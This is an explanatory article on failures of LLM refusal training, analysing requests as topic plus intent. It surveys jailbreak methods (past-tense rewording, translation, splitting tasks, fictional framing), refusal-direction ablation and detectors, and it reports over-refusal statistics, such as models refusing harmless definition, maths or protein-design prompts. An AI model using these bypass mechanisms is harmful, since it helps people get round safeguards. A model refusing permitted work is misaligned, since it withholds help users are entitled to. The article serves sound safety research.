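# Treating harmful requests as a topic combined with an intent: what it explains about failures of refusal training

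## What it means to split a request into topic and intent

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, some of which explains how to hurt people. Developers therefore give their models refusal training, which uses selected examples to teach a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) says that OpenAI's refusal training traditionally treated each prompt as either safe or unsafe and taught the model to either comply fully or refuse outright.

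No set of examples covers every way of wording a harmful request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) notes that refusal training therefore depends on a model generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. Models often do generalise, but they can fail in strange ways. Putting a request in the past tense was often enough to get an answer from leading models of that time. Translating a request or splitting a task into innocent-looking questions can have the same effect.

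In *Jailbroken*, the best-known account of such failures, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) observed that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses far more varied data than safety training does. A model therefore picks up abilities, such as reading unusual text encodings, that the refusal examples probably never covered. When a harmful request arrives in such a form, the model can still follow it but has not learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation and distinguished it from competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation as its hypothesis.

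Mismatched generalisation explains the failures as occurring outside the range of the training examples. It doesn't explain what the model learned within that range. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb might have learned something about the word "bomb", a certain form of question, or harm.

"Make a bomb" and "detect a bomb" share a topic, while "make a bomb" and "make bread" share an intent, to make something. Only "make a bomb" is plainly harmful, so the harm comes from combining the topic with the intent. The composition view proposes that models represent the two separately, and that refusal fails because of how they are combined.

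### Topic, intent, purpose and framing

The topic of a request is its subject matter. "Make a bomb" and "detect a bomb" share the topic of explosives, while the topic of "make bread" is baking. The intent is the action the text asks for, such as making, detecting, summarising or explaining the history of something. The purpose is why the person wants the answer, which the text may not show. Someone who asks how scanners detect a bomb may run an airport or may hope to get a bomb past the scanners, and could use the same words either way. The framing is how the request is presented, for instance through a story, a role, a tense or a polite tone, and it can change while the topic and purpose stay the same.

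Some evaluators already sort requests in roughly this way. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) contains instructions for judging whether two requests ask for the same thing. Sharing topic words is not enough, because the requested action and its outcome must also match, so defaming someone and opposing defamation are different requests. Changing the actor or setting makes no difference if the action and outcome stay the same, which in effect means ignoring framing. Asking for corrections to a quoted text that describes a harmful act counts as a request for corrections, even if the text contains alarming words.

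The word "intent" is confusing because much of the literature uses it to mean the user's purpose. The clearest conflict with the composition view's usage is in *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 115 prompt sets. Each set contains a benign, a malicious and a "dual-use" (ambiguous) version of one task. The versions share a "harm domain", which is close to topic, and a "task type", such as explanation, planning or troubleshooting. They differ in whether the user seems to want the help for good or ill, which the benchmark calls intent. The composition view uses "intent" for something close to task type, which the benchmark holds constant.

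Companies lean towards the same usage. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a published set of rules for model behaviour, pairs the user's "intent and goals" as things an assistant has to make assumptions about. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* warns against misinterpreting a user's intent, and describes training Claude to tell careful discussion of a sensitive topic from an attempt to cause harm. That contrast mixes what the user asks for with why they ask for it.

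Even people find it hard to infer a request's purpose from its text. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to read a prompt, write one sentence on the user's underlying goal, and label the prompt safe or harmful. On prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement about harm had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had picked prompts on which a classifier was unsure, so everyday requests are presumably easier to judge. The annotators' descriptions of the goal also varied, scoring an average of 0.62 for similarity in meaning. Descriptions by the model Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.50 when compared with the human ones.

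Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, puts the dependence into a formula:

H = h(T, I, C)

H is the label, harmful or harmless. T is the text of the request, I the operative intent, and C the context of use, which includes the user's role, the target and any authorisation. The label depends on T, I and C jointly, through a function h whose form is left open. An analyst who takes malicious software apart during an authorised investigation and a criminal who adapts it for release may use the same technical vocabulary. Part of the difference shows in the action they ask for. A user can also claim authorisation, but the text cannot prove it. Schwarz therefore labels the expressed request, meaning what the words ask for, and does not try to label anyone's hidden purpose.

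### Four claims of increasing strength

Evidence for one part of the composition view is easy to mistake for evidence for another. It helps to write the claims out:

1. A reader can describe a request as a topic plus an intent.
2. A model represents the topic and the intent separately.
3. A model computes refusal from both of them.
4. That computation explains why refusal training fails on reworded, translated and divided requests.

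There is little doubt that readers can describe requests by topic and intent. Four annotators who checked the OpenSafeIntent prompt sets accepted all the harm-domain and task-type labels. But a useful way to classify requests may not correspond to anything inside a neural network, and only measurements on the network can show that it does.

Even if a model represents intent and topic separately, it may not use both when deciding whether to refuse. It could refuse a request to make a bomb because of the word "bomb" alone, and it would then also refuse to help detect one. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what refusal depends on by swapping parts of a model's internal state between matched requests. In OLMo-3, an open model, refusal followed a narrow harm signal, and about three-quarters of refusal's causal input lay outside the broader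 moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong. In Llama-3.1, the same kind of swap pointed to broad moral content instead. Neither result shows where the harm signal comes from. It might reflect the combination of an action and a topic, or only the presence of dangerous words.

The claim about failures is the hardest to establish. Even if refusal depends on both topic and intent, the split explains a particular failure only if the change of wording disrupts the model's reading of the topic, its reading of the intent, or the step that combines them. If translating a request leaves all three intact and the model still stops refusing, the failure has some other cause.

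### Looking inside a model

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads a token's vector and adds another vector to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

A direction is a vector in a model's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They usually compute it as a difference in means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result captures whatever distinguishes the two sets on average, so if the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and the harmless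 ones mostly about cooking, the direction will reflect topic as well as harm.

Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how its output changes. If x is an activation and r is the direction, the new activation is x + r. Ablation removes the direction. The new activation is then x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one, and it has no component along r. Because both methods intervene on the model, they can show that a direction affects its behaviour. Arditi and colleagues used them to show that adding a "refusal direction" causes refusal and removing it prevents refusal.

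A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test what information can be read from them. For example, it might turn the activations for "make a bomb" into a score, with higher scores for more harmful requests. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so an operator who wants to block requests must also choose a threshold, and one threshold may not suit every topic. For example, a probe can score "make a bomb" above "detect a bomb" but score a harmful request about tax below both, so a threshold that separates the two bomb requests would miss the tax request.

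### Separate from refusal, or separate from topic

The finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal is easy to confuse with the finding that they represent harmfulness separately from topic.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence about refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared harmful requests that a model had refused with harmful requests it had accepted, and did the same for harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so accepted harmful requests tended to lie near refused harmful ones. At the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The comparison doesn't hold the topic constant, so a harm direction found this way could respond to bombs in general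 rather than to making them.

Testing whether a probe detects harm rather than topic requires matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject in similar wording, such as "make a bomb" and "detect a bomb". Schwarz trained probes on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests and then tried them on 70 such pairs. Across five models, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on the broad mix but only between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. Near-perfect separation on a mixed collection is therefore weak evidence that a probe has isolated harm from subject matter. The activations did contain the distinction, since probes that Schwarz trained directly on matched pairs recovered it in all three of the models he tried.

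Either finding could be true without the other. A model might have separate signals for harm and refusal, but the harm signal might do little more than detect dangerous subjects. Or the harm signal might not depend on subject matter at all, yet be the same direction that triggers refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another separation, between a prompt's topic and the reason a model gives for refusing it. The experimenters rewrote harmful prompts as requests on the same topics that were beyond a model's abilities, then derived a steering direction from the rewritten prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with this direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. This result concerns the content of refusals and does not directly show whether the model separates harm from topic.

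### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative is that refusal depends on surface wording rather than topic or intent. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, attributed needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found something similar in probes. They replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, so that "make a bomb" became "make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified the harmless versions correctly only 8 to 37 per cent of the time. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent.

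This shows that a probe could easily use phrasing as a cue, but refusal itself may depend on other information. Model behaviour gives some independent evidence that phrasing affects refusal. Uppaal and colleagues gave models five wordings of each ambiguous request, all with the same meaning, and in a quarter of cases a model gave safe answers to some wordings and unsafe answers to others. However, these requests were deliberately borderline, so any small change might alter the response.

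Alternatively, the model may represent a request as harmful in its activations and still not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal training) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely in place. *HARC* (2026) builds on that diagnosis with a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions. If this is the usual pattern, the model may combine topic and intent correctly and fail at the later step, where recognizing harm should lead to refusal.

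Uppaal and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They took ambiguous prompts that a model had answered unsafely, showed the model each prompt again, and asked what kind of response would suit it. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, it had failed to detect the risk, whereas choosing a limited answer or a refusal meant it had failed to follow a policy it could state. Both failures were common, and the balance varied widely between models. The composition view is more useful for explaining failures of detection. But the follow-up question itself draws attention to risk, so a correct reply does not prove that the model had noticed the risk when it first answered.

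The remaining rival view is that safety training should judge the response rather than the request. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and one more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral one in full and refused the other. They propose a training reward that multiplies the response's helpfulness score by its safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however innocent the prompt looked. "Detect a bomb" looks like a harmless request, but an answer that listed what detectors miss could still do damage. When someone spreads a task over many questions, the answers may be harmful only in combination. This approach still takes the user's intent into account. Under OpenAI's revised policy, the model should refuse a user who states a clear wish to do harm, even when the request is for general information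 that the policy would otherwise allow.

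## Formal models: what a separable representation would predict

The composition view is easier to test when refusal is expressed as a number. Schwarz's formula doesn't specify how text, intent and context combine to make a request harmful. The simplest possibility is that a model scores the topic and the intent, adds the scores, and refuses when the total passes a threshold. Real models are far messier, but a toy model shows what each version of the view implies.

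### Two rules that fit the same training data

Let t be 1 when the topic is bombs and 0 when it is bread. Let a be 1 when the request is "give instructions for making" and 0 when it is "explain the history of". Suppose refusal training covers three of the four possible requests, omitting the history of bombs.

| Request | t | a | Training label | Rule A: 2t + 0.5a, refuse above 1.25 | Rule B: t + a, refuse above 1.5 |
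|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb | 1 | 1 | refuse | 2.5, refuse | 2, refuse |
| Make bread | 0 | 1 | answer | 0.5, answer | 1, answer |
| History of bread | 0 | 0 | answer | 0, answer | 0, answer |
| History of bombs | 1 | 0 | none | 2, refuse | 1, answer |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but a model following rule A refuses the history question because the topic alone is enough to pass the threshold. A model following rule B answers it because passing the threshold requires both the topic and the intent.

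Suppose someone rewords a request for bomb-making instructions so that the model assigns it a = 0. The score falls to 2 under rule A, which still refuses, and to 1 under rule B, which answers. Rule A still refuses because it gives intent little weight, which is also why it over-refuses. If a model has learned to rely on intent, an attacker may get an answer by disguising it.

### Why training may favour the topic

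The three examples are compatible with either rule, but training favours one of them. When a straight line can separate the two classes, gradient descent on the standard logistic loss tends towards the line with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap to the nearest examples. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) builds a proof on this result. In the bomb example, the nearest requests with opposite labels are "make a bomb" and "make bread", which differ only in topic. The widest-margin rule is therefore "refuse if t is above 0.5", which ignores intent. If the developers add the history of bombs to the training set and label it harmless, the widest-margin rule becomes rule B.

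Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reach a similar conclusion from the way fine-tuning changes a model step by step. Training a model to refuse a prompt x also changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much the two prompts affect the same parameters. Lu and colleagues tracked it during fine-tuning for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful prompts and their lookalikes stayed high throughout, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts also trained it to refuse the lookalikes. But K doesn't show what makes two prompts similar. One of their example lookalikes, "How to kill a python process", resembles a harmful prompt in its wording, but its topic is only computing.

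In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to filling in the missing request. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from harmful training prompts and keep everything else, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 to refuse the original harmful prompts, mixing in harmless examples. After this training, the model refused 71 per cent of the stripped prompts, up from 4 per cent, and 45 per cent of loose paraphrases of them that dropped several details.

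Xue and colleagues then compared two sources of harmless training examples, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 matched examples built from the stripped prompts. On OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that look harmful, the model refused 17 per cent of prompts before any of this training, almost all of them after training with the general instructions, and 59 per cent after training with the matched examples. The matched examples also made the model somewhat less safe, as the share of prompts that got past refusal rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent on one set of harmful prompts.

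This is roughly what the toy model predicts, since a few examples in the right place had more effect than thousands elsewhere. But the model trained with general instructions also refused 96 per cent of school maths problems. A dangerous topic can't explain those refusals, so some of the over-refusal in this experiment was cruder than rule A.

### Reading the parts and combining them

If scores really do add, the score of the missing request follows from the other three:

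score(history of bombs) = score(make a bomb) − score(make bread) + score(history of bread)

Rule A gives 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2, and rule B gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to photographs of birds. The training set has waterbirds on water and landbirds on both land and water, but no waterbirds on land. The paper proves that if each attribute contributes its own additive term to the distribution of images, a classifier can learn to recognise the missing combination. It also proves that the classifier can't generalise to combinations that can't be reached by adding and subtracting the training combinations in this way.

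The classifier recovers the attributes. By analogy, a language model might correctly recognize "bombs" and "history" in a pairing that is new to it. That doesn't determine whether it refuses, because refusal training supplies labels, not scores, and the labels in the example are compatible with a score of either 1 or 2.

Uselis and colleagues work out what separate representation should look like inside a network. They start from three requirements. Simple linear readouts must be able to express every combination of concepts, they must work on all combinations after training on only some, and they must give the same probabilities whichever valid training set they learned from. For concepts with two values each, these requirements force the activation z to be a sum:

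z = u(topic) + u(intent)

They also force the change in z from switching topic to be perpendicular to the change from switching intent. One of the training sets the proof covers consists of an anchor and, for each concept, one example that changes it. The bomb example fits this pattern, with "make bread" as the anchor, "make a bomb" changing the topic and "history of bread" changing the intent. If the representation is separable, subtracting the activations for "make bread" from those for "make a bomb" should give the same vector as subtracting the activations for "history of bread" from those for "history of bombs".

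Uselis and colleagues tested pretrained image models and found a partial fit. On a scale where 1 means that activations are exactly sums of parts, the models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Changes in different concepts shifted activations in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine of about 0.1. Models with a closer fit were also better at recognising unseen combinations. Language models may well fit only partially too, in which case their activations could also carry information about specific pairings.

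That leftover information could matter a great deal. If an activation is exactly the sum u(topic) + u(intent), a linear probe with weights w gives it the score w·u(topic) + w·u(intent), which is also a topic term plus an intent term. A linear probe for harm could then learn rules like A and B, but nothing more complicated.

### When no sum can work

Secretly giving someone poison is harmful, and so is withholding an antidote. Giving an antidote is harmless, and so is withholding poison. Let f be the score of the substance and g the score of the action. The two harmful requests have a total score of

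[f(poison) + g(give)] + [f(antidote) + g(withhold)]

and the two harmless ones have a total of

[f(antidote) + g(give)] + [f(poison) + g(withhold)]

The harmful and harmless totals add up the same four numbers, so they are equal. If both harmful requests scored above the threshold and both harmless ones did not, the harmful total would be larger. Therefore, no choice of weights and threshold can classify all four requests correctly.

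The pattern also occurs in realistic cases. Disabling a smoke alarm in someone else's house is more dangerous than building one, but building a bomb is more dangerous than disabling one. An additive rule can't capture this reversal because it has to rank actions from safe to dangerous in the same order for every topic.

An interaction term removes that restriction:

score = w₁t + w₂a + w₃ta

The product ta is 1 only when t and a are both 1, so including it in the score lets the effect of an action depend on the topic. With t = 1 for poison and a = 1 for giving, the score 1 − t − a + 2ta equals 1 for both harmful requests and 0 for both harmless ones.

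Harmless parts can make a harmful whole without any interaction between them. Under Rule B, "bomb" and "make" each contribute 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5, but together they pass it. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) defines a weakness of image generators by the same pattern, in which every concept is safe in isolation but the image that combines them is unsafe. This pattern doesn't establish that a model does more than add the contributions of the parts. Only reversals like the poison example show that.

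Even a model that has learned how components interact may only add their separate effects when given a new combination. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves this for kernel models, which are mathematically simpler relatives of neural networks, when the similarity between inputs depends only on how many components they share. For a pair of components that appeared in training, the output is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, where f₁ and f₂ each depend on one component and f₁₂ is specific to the pair. For a new pair, f₁₂ is missing and the output is f₁ + f₂. Such a model could memorise all four poison and antidote requests but couldn't work out the fourth from the other three.

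Lippl and Stachenfeld also identify two ways in which training goes wrong even when addition would be enough. In a "memorization leak", the pair-specific term absorbs part of the value that training should have assigned to the individual components, so the model underestimates new pairs. In one of their examples, where the correct answer is the sum of two numbers, the formula gives new pairs two-thirds of their proper value. If scores under rule B shrank in the same proportion, a new harmful pairing that should score 2 would score about 1.33, and the model would answer it. In a "shortcut bias", the model relies on one component that happens to predict most of the training answers. Topic could easily be such a component if most training prompts about weapons are harmful. They found both effects in image networks that they trained on similar tasks, but they did not test language models.

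Interactions are also hard to detect inside a model. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a test on models that take an image and a text together, with four conditions designed so that no rule using only the image or only the text could succeed. A linear readout of the models' internal states could still recover the combination of scene and intent. But most of the same signal could also be recovered from image and text states that the experimenters encoded separately and then joined. A successful readout is therefore weak evidence that the model had combined scene and intent.

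### Predictions for reworded, translated and divided requests

To apply the rules to failures of refusal, let t and a range from 0 to 1, according to how strongly the model registers each part.

A paraphrase that keeps the word "bomb" but disguises the request for instructions might give t = 1 and a = 0.3. The score is 1.3 under rule B, so the model answers, and 2.15 under rule A, so it refuses.

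Translation into a language the model knows less well should weaken both readings. If each falls to 0.7, rule B gives 1.4 and the model answers, while rule A gives 1.75 and it still refuses. If each falls to 0.4, the model answers under both rules. A rule that used only the interaction would be more fragile because it multiplies the weakened readings. At 0.7 each, their product is 49 per cent of its original value, while their sum is 70 per cent.

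Decomposition can work even if the model scores every question correctly. Each question might really have t = 0.5 and a = 0.4, which gives 0.9 under rule B and 1.2 under rule A. Every question falls below the threshold, and neither rule adds up scores across questions.

| Change to the request | What the composition view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The reading of intent falls and the reading of topic holds. Models that answer harmless questions on dangerous topics are the most vulnerable. | Refusal stops although the reading of intent is as strong as before. |
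| Translation | Both readings weaken, and refusal falls furthest in the languages where they weaken most. | Both readings match those for the English request, but the model still answers. |
| Decomposition | Each question scores below the threshold at which the model refuses other requests. | The model answers questions that score above that threshold. |

These tests need measurements of the readings and the threshold that don't come from the failure itself. Otherwise anyone could explain a successful jailbreak afterwards by saying that the reading of intent must have dropped. Decomposition is a much weaker test than the other two because any system that judges requests one at a time will answer a set of individually harmless questions, whether or not it uses topic and intent.

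### Goal and framing: a different cut

Two formal models of jailbreaks divide the prompt into parts other than topic and intent. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) treat a prompt as a "query" joined to a "concept". One of their concepts, "tutorial on making a cake", contains both a topic and an intent. The query is the text around the concept, such as "Tell me how to" or an invitation to imagine a world without ethics. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible and whether the prompt is harmful, and that an attacker can change only the query. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove a lower bound on an attacker's chance of success. The bound grows with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The first assumption is partly true by definition, because if changing a query did alter the possible answers, they would count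 part of that query as belonging to the concept.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division and tries to find it in a model's activations. It writes a prompt as X = S(G, F), where G is the goal, F is the framing and S is whatever process turns the two into text. "Describe how to hotwire a car" is a single goal, so G again includes both topic and intent.

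Their account of refusal borrows from research on human decisions, where people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". Each goal corresponds to a task T, with a vector of rewards r for carrying it out and a vector of penalties b for breaking the model's rules. The framing supplies weights ω(F), and the model complies when

ω(F)ᵀ(r − b) > U

where U is a learned threshold. Suppose there are two considerations, helpfulness and harm, and a harmful task has r − b = (3, −4). With equal weights of 1 the total is −1, so at a threshold of 0 the model refuses. A fictional framing that halves the weight on harm changes the total to 3 − 2 = 1, and the model complies. The goal and its payoffs have stayed the same.

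This conflicts with the composition view's prediction for paraphrase, which is that a disguised request succeeds because the model no longer recognizes what the user is asking for. On Farzam and colleagues' account, the model still recognizes it but gives the harm less weight. Measuring how strongly a model detects intent before and after reframing could distinguish the two accounts. Farzam and colleagues did not estimate the weights, rewards or penalties for any model, so the decision rule motivates their method, but their experiments don't test it directly.

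The method needs pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and pairs that share a framing but differ in goal. Farzam and colleagues built GoalFrameBench to supply them, starting from existing jailbreak prompts and harmless requests. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite each prompt with new goals in the same framing, and with new framings for the same goal. With the bare goals, which have no framing, the dataset contains 6,269 prompts. From these they formed 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing.

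They then trained a small network, ReDAct, on the activations of a language model whose own weights they left unchanged. It converts an activation Φ into a goal vector v_g and a framing vector v_f. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_contrastive + λ₁ · mean of (v_g · v_f)² + λ₂ · L_reconstruction

The contrastive part pulls the goal vectors of two prompts together if they share a goal and pushes them apart if they don't, and it does the same with the framing vectors. The middle part penalises overlap, or "leakage", between the goal and framing vectors. The reconstruction part requires a decoder to rebuild Φ from both vectors, which stops the network from discarding information.

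Farzam and colleagues don't want the leakage to reach zero. Pushing it too low can make the other two parts worse and erase signals about how goal and framing interact, which a safety detector may need. They also argue that it can't reach zero, because many goals and framings don't fit together in a coherent prompt, so knowing one tells you something about the other. This second argument is weaker, because two vectors can be perpendicular on every prompt and still contain identical information, for instance if one stores it only in its first half and the other only in its second.

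A better check is to measure how much of the variation in each vector comes from each factor. In Llama-3-8B, goal accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the goal vector and framing for 18 per cent. In the framing vector, framing accounted for 22 per cent and goal for 18 per cent. The goal vector is therefore fairly selective, while the framing vector is barely so. For Mistral-7B the paper gives two sets of figures, and in one of them goal explains slightly more of the variation in the framing vector than framing does.

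FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, uses only the framing vector. It learns the usual pattern of framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose vector departs too far from it. One version uses the model's last layer, and another uses the layer that best separates 125 harmful from 125 harmless prompts. On GoalFrameBench, across eight models, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.82 and the chosen-layer version 0.74 to 0.94. JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, scored between 0.59 and 0.75. The chosen-layer version beat it on every model, though by only one percentage point on Llama-3-8B.

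Framing alone probably doesn't explain this success. Farzam and colleagues made harmless prompts by putting harmless goals into the framings of harmful ones, so the same film-script pretext appears in both harmful and harmless prompts. A detector couldn't distinguish such prompts using a vector that contained only framing. The detector probably benefits from information about goals that leaks into the framing vector.

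The tests on unfamiliar goals fit that reading. Farzam and colleagues expected FrameShield to work on new kinds of goal because it relies on framing. When they held out whole categories of goal, the chosen-layer version improved on three models, including Llama-3-8B, where accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.83. But accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B.

Farzam and colleagues also trained ReDAct separately on different layers. In the second half of Llama2-7B, the link between goal vectors and goals was strongest at different layers than the link between framing vectors and framings, and other models showed similar differences. Training was faster on layers near the output, which may mean that the two factors are easier to separate there. They suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that models process goal and framing along distinct pathways.

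## Behavioural experiments: changing the action or the wording

A model following Rule A, which relies mostly on topic, refuses both harmless questions about dangerous subjects and harmful requests with a disguised action. A model following Rule B, which refuses only when it detects both a dangerous topic and harmful intent, answers both kinds of request. Experimenters can therefore compare the rules without examining the model's internals, by changing one part of a request and counting the refusals.

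### Same topic, different action

*XSTest*, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, written by editing the safe ones as little as possible. Most of the types change the topic. For instance, a question about killing a Python process is about computing. Two types come much closer to the untrained "history of bombs" request because they keep a sensitive topic and ask for something harmless. One asks for definitions of dangerous or illegal things, and the other asks about violent historical events.

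In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 40 per cent of the definition questions and 32 per cent of the historical ones, as expected under rule A. It was running with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Without them, it refused 4 per cent of each type, or one question in 25. GPT-4 refused one definition question and no historical ones. Removing a paragraph of instructions, with no retraining, therefore moved Llama 2 from something like rule A to something like rule B.

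*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports more recent figures. In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among these models for five sets of prompts.

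| Prompts | Number | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe | 250 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard, labelled harmless | 1,319 | 6.2 | 32.8 |
| FalseReject, labelled harmless | 1,187 | 15.2 | 45.2 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless | 100 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 97 | 70.1 | 95.9 |

These models now do too well on XSTest for it to distinguish between them, although harder collections still produce many needless refusals. The JailbreakBench rows are the most useful for comparing the rules because the benchmark's harmless requests cover the same topics as its harmful ones. A model that judged by topic alone would refuse both sets equally often. All six models refused the harmful set far more often, so they must use something besides topic.

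Jordan also changed the requested action directly. The experiment started with 265 cases in which a model had refused a request for usable content, such as instructions or code, on some tries and answered it on others. A model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and Jordan sent the new version four times. In 263 cases, there were no refusals. If rewriting had made no difference, the expected number of such cases would have been about 29.

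That is a very large effect, but the original requests were borderline for these models, and none came from the openly harmful benchmarks. Jordan also had no control group of paraphrases that still asked for usable content, so gentler wording may have contributed to the effect.

Changing who would benefit from the answer had no such effect. Jordan tested this only on Haiku 4.5, using different versions of the same request. The model refused 75 per cent of the versions that would help other people and 77 per cent of those that would help only the user, a difference well within chance. Haiku's refusals apparently depended on the action in the text, not on the purpose the user gave for it.

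### Where refusal follows harm, and where it follows the topic

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, varied both topic and harm across 300 requests. They covered ten topics, including weapons, fraud and hate speech, with 30 requests per topic, and five levels of harm, from clearly safe educational questions to clearly harmful requests. Four models (GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each predicted whether they would refuse a request, then responded to it in a fresh conversation.

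Refusal rose abruptly with harm, from 0.3 per cent of level 3 requests, which Gondil classed as borderline, to 57 per cent of level 4 requests, classed as likely harmful. Gondil also tried each request in several wordings, and the models tended to refuse either most of them or few of them. No model had more than one request that it refused between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. We would expect both results if the models refused requests above some threshold of harm. Topic alone can't explain the jump, because every topic appears at every level.

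The levels are only a rough measure of intent, though. A level 4 request might ask for a different action from a level 3 request, or for the same action in more detail. The level 5 requests also came from an existing benchmark of harmful prompts, so their style may differ from the rest.

Gondil's breakdown by topic shows how often the models' predictions were wrong, not how often they refused. Between 8 and 14 per cent of predictions about weapons requests were wrong, while the two Claude models made almost no errors on hate speech. Gondil attributes this to the overlap between legitimate and harmful interest in weapons. If so, the topic alone nearly determines whether Claude will refuse a request about hate speech, but its response to a weapons request depends on the action. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its predictions were least accurate on hate speech.

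*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the task fixed and changed the topic. Each of its 47 protein-design tasks had three versions, in which the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen. Across 19 models, refusals became more common as the target became more dangerous, even though the setting was always legitimate research.

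Refusal rates ranged from less than 1 per cent of the 141 prompts for several models to 95 per cent for Kimi K2.6. At that rate, Kimi must have refused more than four-fifths of the prompts about ordinary human proteins. It seems to have treated protein design as a dangerous topic in itself.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate for human proteins from its rate for the most dangerous group. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 79 percentage points, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But Grok may have relied heavily on topic, since the prompts about dangerous proteins also described legitimate research. Grok also refused all 15 prompts in a separate set that asked for openly harmful results involving the same kinds of dangerous protein. Since it already refused at least 79% of the legitimate prompts about these proteins, changing the intent could have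 raised its refusal rate by at most 21 points, far less than the 79-point effect of changing the topic. This comparison is approximate because the harmful prompts used different templates, but Grok's results look much more like rule A than Jordan's results do.

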